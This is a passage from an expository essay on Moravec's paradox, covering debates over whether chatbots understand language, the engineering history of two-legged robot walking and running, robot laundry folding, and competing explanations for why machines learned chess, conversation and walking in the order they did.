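The Finnish result complicates this account a little. If only the amount of text mattered, a model should have been noticeably worse at passing for a Finn. Perhaps much of what it learned from English carries over, so a new language needs less text than the first. Or there may be enough Finnish on the internet.

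### Whether talking shows understanding

Many people infer intelligence from good writing. *AI and its consequences for the written word*, a 2024 article, cites the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's saying that what is dimly said is dimly thought. It warns that chatbot users tend to assume the inverse, that whatever is clearly said is clearly thought. The inverse doesn't follow logically from the saying, though it may still be true.

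The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against inferring understanding from conversation in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to match the shapes of the symbols and send back answers so good that they think he knows the language. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, since a program also handles symbols by their form, and that no program could understand anything just by running.

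A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand a word. This disagreement has remained unresolved for over forty years, partly because no conversation could settle it. If Searle is right, even a flawless program would understand nothing, so better chatbots are no evidence against him.

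In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. It would pass the Turing test but have, he said, the intelligence of a toaster. His thought experiment shows that good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but nobody could build the machine. If only ten tokens were sensible at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations 100 tokens long, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A language model has only a few hundred billion weights and must reply to sentences that weren't in its training data, so it can't work mainly by looking up replies.

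In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a testable objection. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from their patterns alone. It does well until one islander, attacked by a bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, perhaps because so many people have written on the subject. That would suggest that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story allowed.

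In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the activity inside the network. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The model had evidently built up something like a board and was using it to predict moves. Othello is tiny compared with the world people talk about, so the experiment shows what training on prediction can produce, but not how much of it happens in a chatbot.

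By Weizenbaum's standard, current models understand a good deal, because they draw valid conclusions from what a user tells them, sometimes in mathematics that few people can follow. A comment in *Nature*, reproduced in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the answer to Turing's question about flexible, general competence "looks like 'yes'". The best evidence on the other side comes from failures that are surprising in such fluent systems. For example, some chatbots could explain the rules of chess but then broke them.

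The Turing test contributes less to this dispute than its fame suggests. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges made small talk in 61 percent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Judges who thought a witness was human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. A *Science* article described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) objects to measuring AI by how well it imitates people at all.

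Questions about bodily experience were among the least useful to the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment, even though a machine has only read about such experience. This is probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Experts may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers, published in 2025, in which the language model could supply the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

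## Why walking on two legs was hard, and how robots learned it

A two-legged robot has to correct its balance constantly while on its feet, and if a correction comes a second late, it may already be falling. Deep Blue, by contrast, could spend three minutes on a move, and a chatbot can harmlessly pause before it replies.

### The inverted pendulum

To work out how fast a robot falls, engineers often replace it with a single weight on top of a weightless leg, at the height of the robot's centre of mass. This inverted pendulum behaves much like a broom that someone is balancing upright on one palm. In the simplest version, which *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) describes, the weight stays at a constant height and moves only horizontally:

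acceleration = (g/h) × x

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), h is the height of the centre of mass, and x is its horizontal distance from the point of support. When the centre of mass is even slightly to one side of the support, it accelerates away from it, which increases x and therefore the acceleration.

An adult-sized robot might have an h of 0.9 metres. If it starts at rest with a lean of 1 cm and doesn't correct it, the lean after t seconds is cosh(ωt) centimetres, where ω is the square root of g/h, or about 3.3 per second. The function cosh starts at 1 and soon grows almost exponentially.

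| Time | Lean | Capture point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.4 cm | 2.3 cm |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.7 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 0.75 seconds | 6 cm | 12 cm |
| 1 second | 14 cm | 27 cm |

The capture point is the spot where the robot would have to put its support to come to rest upright. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) calculates it as x + v/ω, where v is the speed of the centre of mass. As long as this point is under the robot's feet, the robot can recover without stepping by pressing harder with its toes or heels to shift the point of support. If its toes are 15 cm in front of its ankles, the robot in the table has about 0.8 seconds before it must step.

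A shove can use up that time at once. If it sets the body moving at half a metre per second, the capture point jumps forward by 15 cm. A robot half as tall has about 30 percent less time.

The pendulum also leaves out much of what makes walking difficult. A robot's feet can push on the floor but can't pull on it, so its heels can't hold it back when it leans too far forward, as the bolts on a factory arm would. With every step, the robot's weight moves from one leg to the other in a fraction of a second, and the landing foot jolts the whole body. The motors have limited strength and take time to respond, so a correction may be too weak or too late. The computer also has to coordinate typically 20 or 30 joints without exact measurements of how high, firm or slippery the next patch of ground will be.

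### From WABOT-1 to the falls of 2015

The simplest way to avoid falling is to keep the centre of mass above the supporting foot and move so slowly that momentum hardly matters. Engineers call this static walking. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo used it in WABOT-1, the first full-sized robot in human form, which they completed in 1973. According to Waseda University's *Biped Walking Robot*, its legs took 45 seconds per step.

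The rest of WABOT-1 was surprisingly close to the electronic person of fiction. Waseda University's *WABOT* describes a robot that could converse in Japanese, judge distances with artificial eyes and ears, and carry things in hands with touch sensors. Its builders estimated that it had the mental faculties of a child of eighteen months. Most children of that age can walk across a room, while WABOT-1 took 45 seconds over a step. The estimate of its mental faculties was generous too, but it shows that some engineers in the early 1970s were trying to combine speech, senses and movement in one machine.

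The same laboratory had cut the time to ten seconds a step by 1980. In 1984 its WL-10RD took 1.3 seconds, using force sensors in the ankles and hips to control the shift from one foot to the other. By then the robot was walking dynamically, so stopping partway through a step could make it fall.

A robot that moves at a normal pace has to allow for its own momentum. The usual method relied on the zero moment point, the place under the foot where the ground's push acts without tipping the body. In the pendulum equation, it takes the place of the fixed support:

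acceleration = (g/h) × (x − p)

Here x and p are the positions of the centre of mass and the zero moment point along the floor. An engineer chooses where the feet will land, requires p to stay inside the soles, and works out how the body must move. To slow down, for example, the robot needs p in front of its centre of mass. If the calculation puts p beyond the toes, the foot will start to tip and the plan will fail.

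Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), dates this method to about 1969. Honda spent years making it work well. It started its walking programme in 1986, kept it secret for ten years, and in December 1996 presented P2, a robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing 210 kg. The much smaller and lighter ASIMO followed in 2000. ASIMO walked smoothly on floors its engineers knew, but this method depends on the ground matching the computer's model of it. At a demonstration in 2006, ASIMO fell on a short flight of stairs.

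Marc Raibert, then at Carnegie Mellon, took nearly the opposite approach in the early 1980s. He built a one-legged machine that couldn't stand still and stayed up by hopping. One part of its controller set how hard the leg pushed off, another used the hip to keep the body level, and a third chose where the foot would land. To keep a steady speed, the foot should land ahead of the hip by half the distance the body travels while the foot is on the ground. At one metre per second, with the foot down for 0.2 seconds, that is 10 cm. Landing the foot further forward slows the machine, and further back speeds it up.

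Raibert's group extended these rules to machines with two and four legs. The machines recovered well from shoves, but they drew their power from pumps in the laboratory and couldn't see the ground or pick a safe place to step.

In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer showed that a pair of legs could walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. Gravity supplied the energy, and the natural swing of the legs set the rhythm. Brooks thinks people walk partly like this, with springy tendons that store energy from one step for the next. McGeer's walkers couldn't turn, climb or stop on purpose, and a fairly small bump could knock them over, but they showed how much of walking a well-shaped body can do without calculation.

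Later controllers combined planning with quick recovery. *Capture Steps* (2020), from the University of Bonn, describes a robot that fits a pendulum model to its motion and uses it to calculate when and where to step after a push. The robot still needed a fairly accurate model of how it was moving.

Outside the laboratory, robots were much less reliable. In June 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California. Robots had to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, deal with rubble and climb stairs, while human operators helped over a poor radio link. Many fell, some while trying to open the door or get out of the car. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, had wheels at its knees, so it could kneel and roll between tasks instead of walking.

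A door that sticks changes the forces on a robot's whole body, and its designers had to anticipate this. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) gives a similar reason for the move away from planned walking. Planning methods could produce stable steps in theory but adapted badly to rough ground and unexpected pushes.

### Practice in simulation

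Most recent walking robots learn to walk through reinforcement learning in simulation. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) developed an unusually fast version at Amazon, described in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*.

The controller is a neural network. It typically receives the angle and speed of every joint, readings from a motion sensor, and the desired walking speed. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and the motors move the joints towards those angles. The network starts with random weights, so the first simulated robots collapse.

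A physics program calculates what happens to the robot in steps of a few thousandths of a second. It runs on a graphics chip, where thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 4,096 of them, so each simulated second gave the network more than an hour of experience.

Earlier researchers often scored robots on more than 20 criteria, but Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. The robot earns points for moving and turning at the requested speed, for lifting its feet to about the right height, and for every moment it stays up. It loses points for tilting its torso, crossing its feet, bending its joints into extreme positions or moving jerkily. If anything but its feet touches the ground, the attempt ends. The penalties start small and increase as the robots learn to stay up longer, because a robot that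 is just starting to learn has trouble finding out what works if it loses points for everything. One time in five, the requested speed is zero, so the robot also learns to stand.

A second network learns to predict how many points will follow from each action, and the training program adjusts the controller towards actions with higher predictions. Points further in the future count for less. In the walking experiments, their value fell by 3 percent per correction. At 50 corrections per second, a common rate for such robots, a point half a second away is worth about half as much as one now. This scoring suits walking because a robot that doesn't keep its balance usually falls quickly.

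A controller trained in only one simulated world may exploit that world's errors, such as a floor with slightly more grip than any real floor has. Seo and colleagues therefore varied the robot's weight, the friction of the ground, the strength of the motors' response and the delay before each movement. They also shoved the robots every few seconds. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which adapts McGeer's idea to train a powered robot, gives typical ranges. Friction varied from 0.3, which is quite slippery, to 1.0. The torso of a 33 kg robot could be up to 1 kg lighter or 3 kg heavier than normal, and every five seconds a shove changed the body's speed by up to half a metre per second in each direction.

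The engineers then copy the finished network onto a real robot. This simulation-to-reality transfer works best if the real robot is within the range of the simulated ones, because the network can then treat it as another variation. In the *Multi-Gait* experiments, the network needed no further training on the real robot. If the robot stumbles, engineers usually correct the simulation and train the network again, so faster training lets them fix the problem sooner.

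Seo and colleagues trained their walking controllers in 15 minutes on a single gaming graphics card and ran them on two commercial robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. That time excludes the years other people spent on the simulator and the robots. The paper's evidence from the real robots is mainly video, with no count of how often they fell. Still, 15 minutes is short compared with the 14 years Honda needed to get from its first experimental legs to ASIMO.

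This method grew out of work in 2017 and 2018, when researchers used randomised simulations to train robot arms and vision systems. By 2022 a team led by Nikita Rudin had trained four-legged robots to walk in minutes. Brooks wrote in 2025 that the big humanoid companies seemed to be adding reinforcement learning to the zero moment point method. He noted that they were secretive about the details, so he was partly guessing. The published recipe from Seo and colleagues does not use the zero moment point in its scoring.

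Researchers often add recordings of people to a robot's training to get it to run. *Push the Limit* (2026) trained a robot 1.8 metres tall using less than five minutes of recordings of people standing, turning, walking and running. A lightened version of the robot ran 100 metres in 14 seconds on a standard athletics track, and the researchers checked the distance with a tape measure and the time with video. In *SPRINT*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) got the smaller G1 robot to a top speed of six metres per second.

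### The races

Racing robots improved even faster. Only six of the 21 starters finished the first Beijing half marathon. The table shows the main results from that race onwards, along with the men's world records.

| Event | Robot's time | Date | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | April 2025 | |
| Half marathon | 50:26 | April 2026 | 57:20 |
| 400 metres | 38.15 seconds | 23 August 2026 | 43.03 seconds |
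| 100 metres | 9.39 seconds | 22 August 2026 | 9.58 seconds |
| 100 metres | 8.86 seconds | 25 August 2026 | 9.58 seconds |
| 100 metres | 8.64 seconds | 26 August 2026 | 9.58 seconds |

The smartphone maker Honor built the robot that won the 2026 half marathon, and it navigated the course on its own. Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026) attributes much of its endurance to a cooling system, adapted from Honor's phones, that pumped water past the hot motors in its joints. The robot had simple blades instead of the five-fingered hands on Honor's assistant robot. It ran well partly because its designers gave up hands, which a household robot needs.

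Another Honor robot finished sooner, in 48:19, but a person was steering it by remote control. The rules added 20 percent to its time, for a result of 57:59, slower than the human record. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega reports that only about 40 percent of the robots found their own way and people steered the rest. One robot ran into a barrier, and another collapsed after the finish.

The shorter races took place that August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams to an indoor speed-skating arena in Beijing, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Reports disagree about how fast robots ran the year before. OhMyGeek!'s *Los robots Tiangong bajan de los nueve segundos en los 100 metros* (2026) gives the winning time in 2025 as 21.50 seconds, while Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets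 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) puts the best time that year at just over 12. Neither time was close to Usain Bolt's world record.

The runners had particular trouble stopping. After its 8.86-second run, Tiangong Ultra hit a padded barrier beyond the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Hitting a solid wall at the average speed of the final would be about as hard an impact for a robot as a fall from nearly seven metres. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes the finalists collapsing one after another past the line, some so badly that helpers carried them away on stretchers.

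The track was also level and clear, and the robot had a map of it, which removed many of the difficulties of ordinary ground. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* reports that the developers had designed Tiangong Ultra specifically for track and field, and upgraded its joints, reduced its weight and made it more streamlined for these games.

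Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, still calls the sprint a significant milestone. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), he points out that balance, impacts and motor strain all get harder to manage as speed increases. But he thinks the fall raises more important questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, and recover from a mistake and keep working.

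Some researchers have begun to work on both speed and these problems. Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Autonomy*, trained a G1 to run at up to 3.3 metres per second and used the same controller to steer it round obstacles outdoors. That top speed is less than a third of Tiangong Ultra's average in the final, though the G1 is a much smaller robot.

### Stairs, gaps and covered cameras

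Robots have become much better at walking on difficult ground since the DARPA contest. In *STEP* (2026), a robot with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, completed 98 of 100 trials without help. It climbed 20 cm stairs, got onto a 40 cm platform, crossed stepping stones and stepped over a 70 cm gap. Both failures came at the gap. Another robot, in *SSR* (2026), walked 1.3 kilometres through an old industrial park, over stairs, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a misstep. The walk took 40 minutes, at an average of about two kilometres per hour, which is less than half the walking speed of most people.

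A robot needs its camera more on some ground than on others. In *CAP* (2026), a G1 completed 39 of 40 trials with its camera clear or partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it managed the stairs in all five attempts but failed every attempt at the platform, the gap and the mixed course. A robot can feel its way up a regular staircase because the steps are all alike, but it can't feel a gap before it reaches the edge.

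Robots can't always manage stairs by feel alone. In *UniPoint* (2026), a controller without vision got up or down stairs in only 12 of 20 trials, compared with 16 of 20 on slopes. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports 93 percent success on irregular outdoor stairs for a robot that measured the steps with a camera and 20 percent for one that couldn't see them.

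A 93 percent success rate is impressive for research but poor for daily life. If each trial was one staircase, a robot attempting ten staircases would climb them all only about half the time. A perfect score on a small test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a robot that fails one time in ten still has about a 12 percent chance of succeeding in 20 trials in a row.

It is unclear how new the ground was to the robots. The researchers chose the obstacles, and in *UniPoint* most of the real ones were easier than the hardest the robot had met in simulation. The stair study also tested steps taller than the 16 cm maximum used in training, and success fell from 97.5 percent at 16 cm to 82.7 percent at 22 cm. None of these tests seems to have included a dog or a toy in the robot's way.

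A fall is also more serious in a house than in a laboratory. Brooks warns that when a robot loses its balance, its powerful motors pump energy into the legs, which can then hit anyone nearby. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, so videos of people standing beside small humanoids can be misleading about the danger of larger ones. Most kitchens would make it hard to follow his advice to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

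### Folding laundry

Household work also requires dexterous manipulation, which means using touch as well as sight to handle varied objects with hands or grippers. Cloth is especially hard to handle. A wooden block can rest on one of six faces, but a towel can crumple in countless ways, and part of it is usually hidden.

Most current systems learn from people. Someone repeatedly steers a pair of robot arms through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Many networks also take a written instruction, such as "Fold the t-shirt", and researchers call these vision-language-action models.

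The training sets can be small. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used 37 hours of recordings of robots folding shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. In its test, the robot had to take an item out of a basket, spread it on a table and fold it within five minutes. A shop employee, the standard in the 2016 survey's laundry question, usually folds a shirt in under a minute.

*ALOE* (2026) lists the ways a robot can fail at folding a shirt. The robot may close its gripper on nothing, pick up several layers at once, shake the shirt over and over, start folding before the shirt is flat, or have to flatten it again halfway through. Adults make some of these mistakes too, but they usually notice immediately.

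Success rates depend heavily on the task and the system. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts at short, familiar tasks on a table. One task was stacking cubes, much like Builder's job at MIT more than fifty years earlier. The arm succeeded at stacking nine times out of ten, while a similar network without the extra training succeeded six times out of ten.

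Results for cloth can be much worse. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on cheap equipment that other laboratories can copy. One of them, an older system called ACT, folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions and in none of five under unfamiliar ones. Across all its tasks, it succeeded 18 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 8 percent in unfamiliar ones. These figures show how much a change of conditions can matter, but they don't represent the best robots of late 2026.

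Researchers often test better systems only on the objects used in training. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that folded clothes better than a strong earlier model after 6.5 hours of demonstrations. The tests changed where things were placed but kept the same objects. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test new ones, which a robot doing a family's laundry would encounter most weeks.

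Robot folding is now common enough to have a competition. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) describes entering one as an independent researcher and placing first of 62 teams in simulation, then second in the final with real robots. His system monitored each fold for signs of failure and chose among several possible next movements. The rankings don't measure how often the winners would succeed in an ordinary bedroom, but one person could now compete at a task that Brooks had listed among robotics' unsolved problems eight years earlier.

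A household robot also has to get to the laundry. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tests whether a humanoid can pick up clothes from a bed, carry them to a washing machine, put them in and close the lid. If the robot stops a few centimetres off, its hands will be in the wrong place. During the August games, China's official newspaper, the *People's Daily*, wrote that housekeeping and caregiving robots were "still in the pilot and validation phase", according to ABC News. The newspaper was otherwise enthusiastic about the industry, so it had little reason to understate what the robots could do.

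### Brooks's case against learning from video

Brooks doubts that the present approach will produce skilled hands, and his main argument is about touch. He describes an experiment from the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long, though she can still see and can feel the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, which is far more than any robot hand has.

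In 2025, companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing chores. Brooks argued that video leaves out the forces that matter. Before engineers trained networks on speech, pictures and text, they already knew how to record them in a form that people could understand. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

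The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingertips and then suddenly lost that feeling, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the start. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work requires.

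An older remark of his also complicates the argument. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III* (2018), he wrote that a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber, with no feeling at its tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. The person still feels some force through the handle, but if they can do that much with two plastic fingers, much of the difficulty must lie in deciding what to do with them, and better touch sensors alone won't solve it.

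Another objection is that video might contain more about touch than Brooks expects. He admits that language models already surprised him by succeeding without any experience of the physical world. But their training text contains people's descriptions of the world, whereas a video of someone doing a chore doesn't record how hard they are gripping the plate.

Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has one too, since his company's chips are used to train many humanoids. Scientific American quotes Huang saying in March 2025 that the problem was only "a few-years-away".

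Robots that fold T-shirts won't settle the disagreement, because the task needs little touch. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, points out that the gripper only has to open and close, and that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. He has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass. In one, a robot has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button.

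## Whether the order was reversed, and the explanations for it

Children learn to walk, then to converse, then to play chess. Whether machines learned these skills in exactly the reverse order depends on how well a machine must perform each one to count as having learned it.

| Ability | First working demonstration | Level of the best people | Reliable everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 1957, when an IBM program played complete games | 1997 in a single match, beyond doubt about ten years later | Around 1980, with home chess computers |
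| Conversation | 1966 with ELIZA, or about 2020 if the conversation has to be open | No agreed test, though a model passed for an ordinary stranger in 2025 | From late 2022, though chatbots still make mistakes |
| Walking on two legs | 1973, at 45 seconds per step | 2026, for running on a prepared course | Not yet |

In everyday use, the order was completely reversed. People could buy a chess computer around 1980 and talk to a chatbot in late 2022, but they still can't buy a two-legged robot that reliably gets around the house every day. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that over 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to research, data gathering or entertainment.

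The dates when machines matched the best people also follow the reversed order, but conversation came only about a year before running, and the comparison is uneven because a chatbot had to pass for an ordinary stranger while a robot had to outrun the fastest people alive. Robots matched an ordinary adult on a level floor much earlier. Honda's ASIMO could jog at about six kilometres per hour by 2005, 17 years before ChatGPT.

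If ELIZA's keyword tricks count as conversation, machines were first shown playing chess, then conversing, then walking. If they don't, robots were walking almost half a century before a program could converse.

Chess comes first by all of these standards, so the claim that chess was early is safer than the claim that walking was last. Three tasks can come in only six orders, so a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

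Walking now looks easier than chess or conversation if difficulty is measured by computation, as Moravec measured it. Controllers for walking without a camera often have fewer than a million weights. At two arithmetic operations per weight and 50 corrections per second, such a controller needs at most 100 million operations per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the equivalent of three trillion instructions per second. Llama 3.1 405B needs about eight trillion operations to write ten tokens, which a person can read in a second or two.

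The gap in training is far bigger. Seo and colleagues needed fifteen minutes on a top gaming graphics card to train walking, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations. Training Llama took about 400 million times as many. But Moravec's sentence was about a one-year-old, and a robot that walks without seeing has much less to do than a one-year-old who spots a toy across the room, gets to it and picks it up.

### Which tasks people compare

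In January 2026, Narayanan complained that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox and offered an explanation for why it seems true. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* sorts tasks into four groups.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

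The tasks that get attention in AI are mostly ones where people and machines differ in ability. Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe, which are easy for both, and no one writes about them. Predicting stock prices and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, and they get little serious attention because hardly anyone makes progress on them. Soccer is easier for people, and AI researchers like it because human players show that it is possible. Web search is easier for machines, and companies invest in it because it saves people so much work.

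Ignoring the other groups could make the paradox appear even if there were no reversal. Suppose each group contains 1,000 tasks, so the correlation between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is 0. If researchers notice every task that is easy for one and hard for the other, but only 100 from each of the two groups on which people and machines agree, the correlation among the tasks they notice is about −0.8, where −1 would mean a perfect reversal.

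Memory may have the same effect. People repeat the story of a computer that beats the world chess champion but needs someone to move its pieces, because it is a good story, and they rarely mention that a computer and a child can both add two and three.

Some of Narayanan's examples are awkward. Most people can kick a ball around, but few can play soccer well, and searching the web by hand would be more slow than difficult. Stock prices are hard to predict partly because traders act on any pattern they find, which tends to remove it. These problems still support his broader point, because they show how much the result depends on who sorts the tasks.

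Defenders of the paradox can reply that it was never about all tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes this view in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as one of four fallacies in AI research. On this reading, Moravec and Minsky were correcting a mistaken expectation, and a few clear counterexamples are enough to do that.

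I think this reply works for the modest claim that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. It doesn't help anyone use the paradox to forecast, for example, that machines will automate scientific research before laundry. Mitchell's examples show the risk. The year before ChatGPT came out, she listed carrying on a conversation, along with walking down a crowded sidewalk, among the things that had turned out hardest for machines.

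Researchers have since run something close to the test Narayanan wanted, at least for tasks on a screen. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave people and language models several families of puzzles. It measured difficulty by how long people took to answer correctly and how many reasoning tokens models used before giving a valid answer. Within each family of puzzles, those that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Correlations between different models were about as high.

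Across all families, the correlation was negative. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people. A bigger maze is harder for both people and models, and the reversal appears only between different kinds of puzzles.

An ordinary maze-solving program would finish these mazes almost instantly, so they are hard for language models but not for machines in general. Researchers also chose the families, and only a small number of them, and Narayanan criticizes the older evidence for the same reason.

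*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents, AI systems that operate a computer by themselves, on long everyday jobs. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76 percent were hard for the agents, compared with 57 percent of tasks of half an hour to two hours and 44 percent of shorter ones. Tasks that take people longer were therefore more often hard for the agents too, which is the opposite of the paradox. But only 11 percent of the short tasks were easy for the agents, because even a quick job on a computer can require a lot of looking and clicking.

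### Two later breakthroughs

Inventing an explanation for three dates is easy once they are known. Image recognition and trained walking are a better test of Moravec's and Minsky's explanations, because both breakthroughs came long after the two men published them.

Image recognition improved suddenly in 2012. In a yearly contest using the ImageNet collection of photographs, programs had to name the main object in each photograph, with five guesses and 1,000 categories to choose from. That year a neural network called AlexNet got about 15 percent wrong, while the next best entry got 26 percent wrong. Three researchers in Toronto had trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards. Within about three years, the best networks made fewer errors on this test than a person who had practised for it.

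Two-legged walking became much easier once robots could practise it in simulation, where a fall costs nothing and a program can score every movement.

### A billion years of practice

Moravec's explanation was based on evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors had to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people were still bad at it. He gave the example of William Shanks, who spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, but got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

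If Moravec is right, the older an ability is, the more computation a machine should need for it. He estimated the figure for the retina by multiplying three numbers. The retina reports on about a million points of an image, roughly ten times per second, and a vision program needed about 100 instructions to do the same for one point, which gives a billion instructions per second.

Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain was much less certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate, from 1974, was about a trillion operations per second. In *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by the number of nerve cells and got ten trillion. Later he scaled by volume instead, because cells elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger, and got 100 trillion.

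Moravec thought chess supported the last figure. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as Kasparov, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

Image recognition supports Moravec better. In the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. Narayanan points out that researchers had largely worked out the science behind neural networks like AlexNet in the 1980s, but that the networks needed graphics chips to work well. Moravec was therefore closer to right about vision, though the labelled photographs mattered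 too. But in 1991 he had listed neural networks among the fads that produce a few nice demonstrations and then get stuck.

Conversation fits the evolutionary account badly. Language evolved much more recently than eyesight, so conversation should have been nearly as easy for machines as chess, but it took 28 years longer and far more computation. A defender could reply that people draw on much older knowledge of the world when they talk. That may well be true, but then the account would have fitted equally well if machines had learned to converse early.

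For decades, walking fitted the idea that skills which evolved long ago are hard to engineer. It fits less well now that small neural networks can control walking. Some other ancient skills were never hard for engineers. Insects have been flying for more than 300 million years, yet an autopilot could hold an aeroplane level in 1914.

Moravec also attached dates to his account. In 1991 he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, robots that learned from experience in the 2010s, robots that rehearsed in simulation in the 2020s, and robots that could reason in the 2030s. Rehearsal in simulation arrived on time, even slightly early. Cooking is late, and programs that can reason about almost any subject arrived before a robot that can reliably clean a bathroom.

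Narayanan calls the evolutionary story highly dubious. He suspects that reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, so abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn easily. Moravec partly agreed, since he called deliberate reasoning a thin veneer that works only because older knowledge supports it.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) proposes measuring the evolutionary effect by how much people differ at a task. If evolution has perfected a skill, nearly everyone should be about equally good at it. But people may also be equally good at something because they all practise it every day. For example, most adults in rich countries can read a street sign, although humans did not evolve to read.

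### What people don't notice themselves doing

Minsky's explanation is more about why the order surprised people than about why some abilities are harder for machines. He argued that people are more aware of simple mental processes that work badly than of complicated ones that work perfectly, so they can't trust their offhand judgements about which abilities are simple. For example, someone struggling with a chess problem notices the steps in their reasoning but not how they recognised the board.

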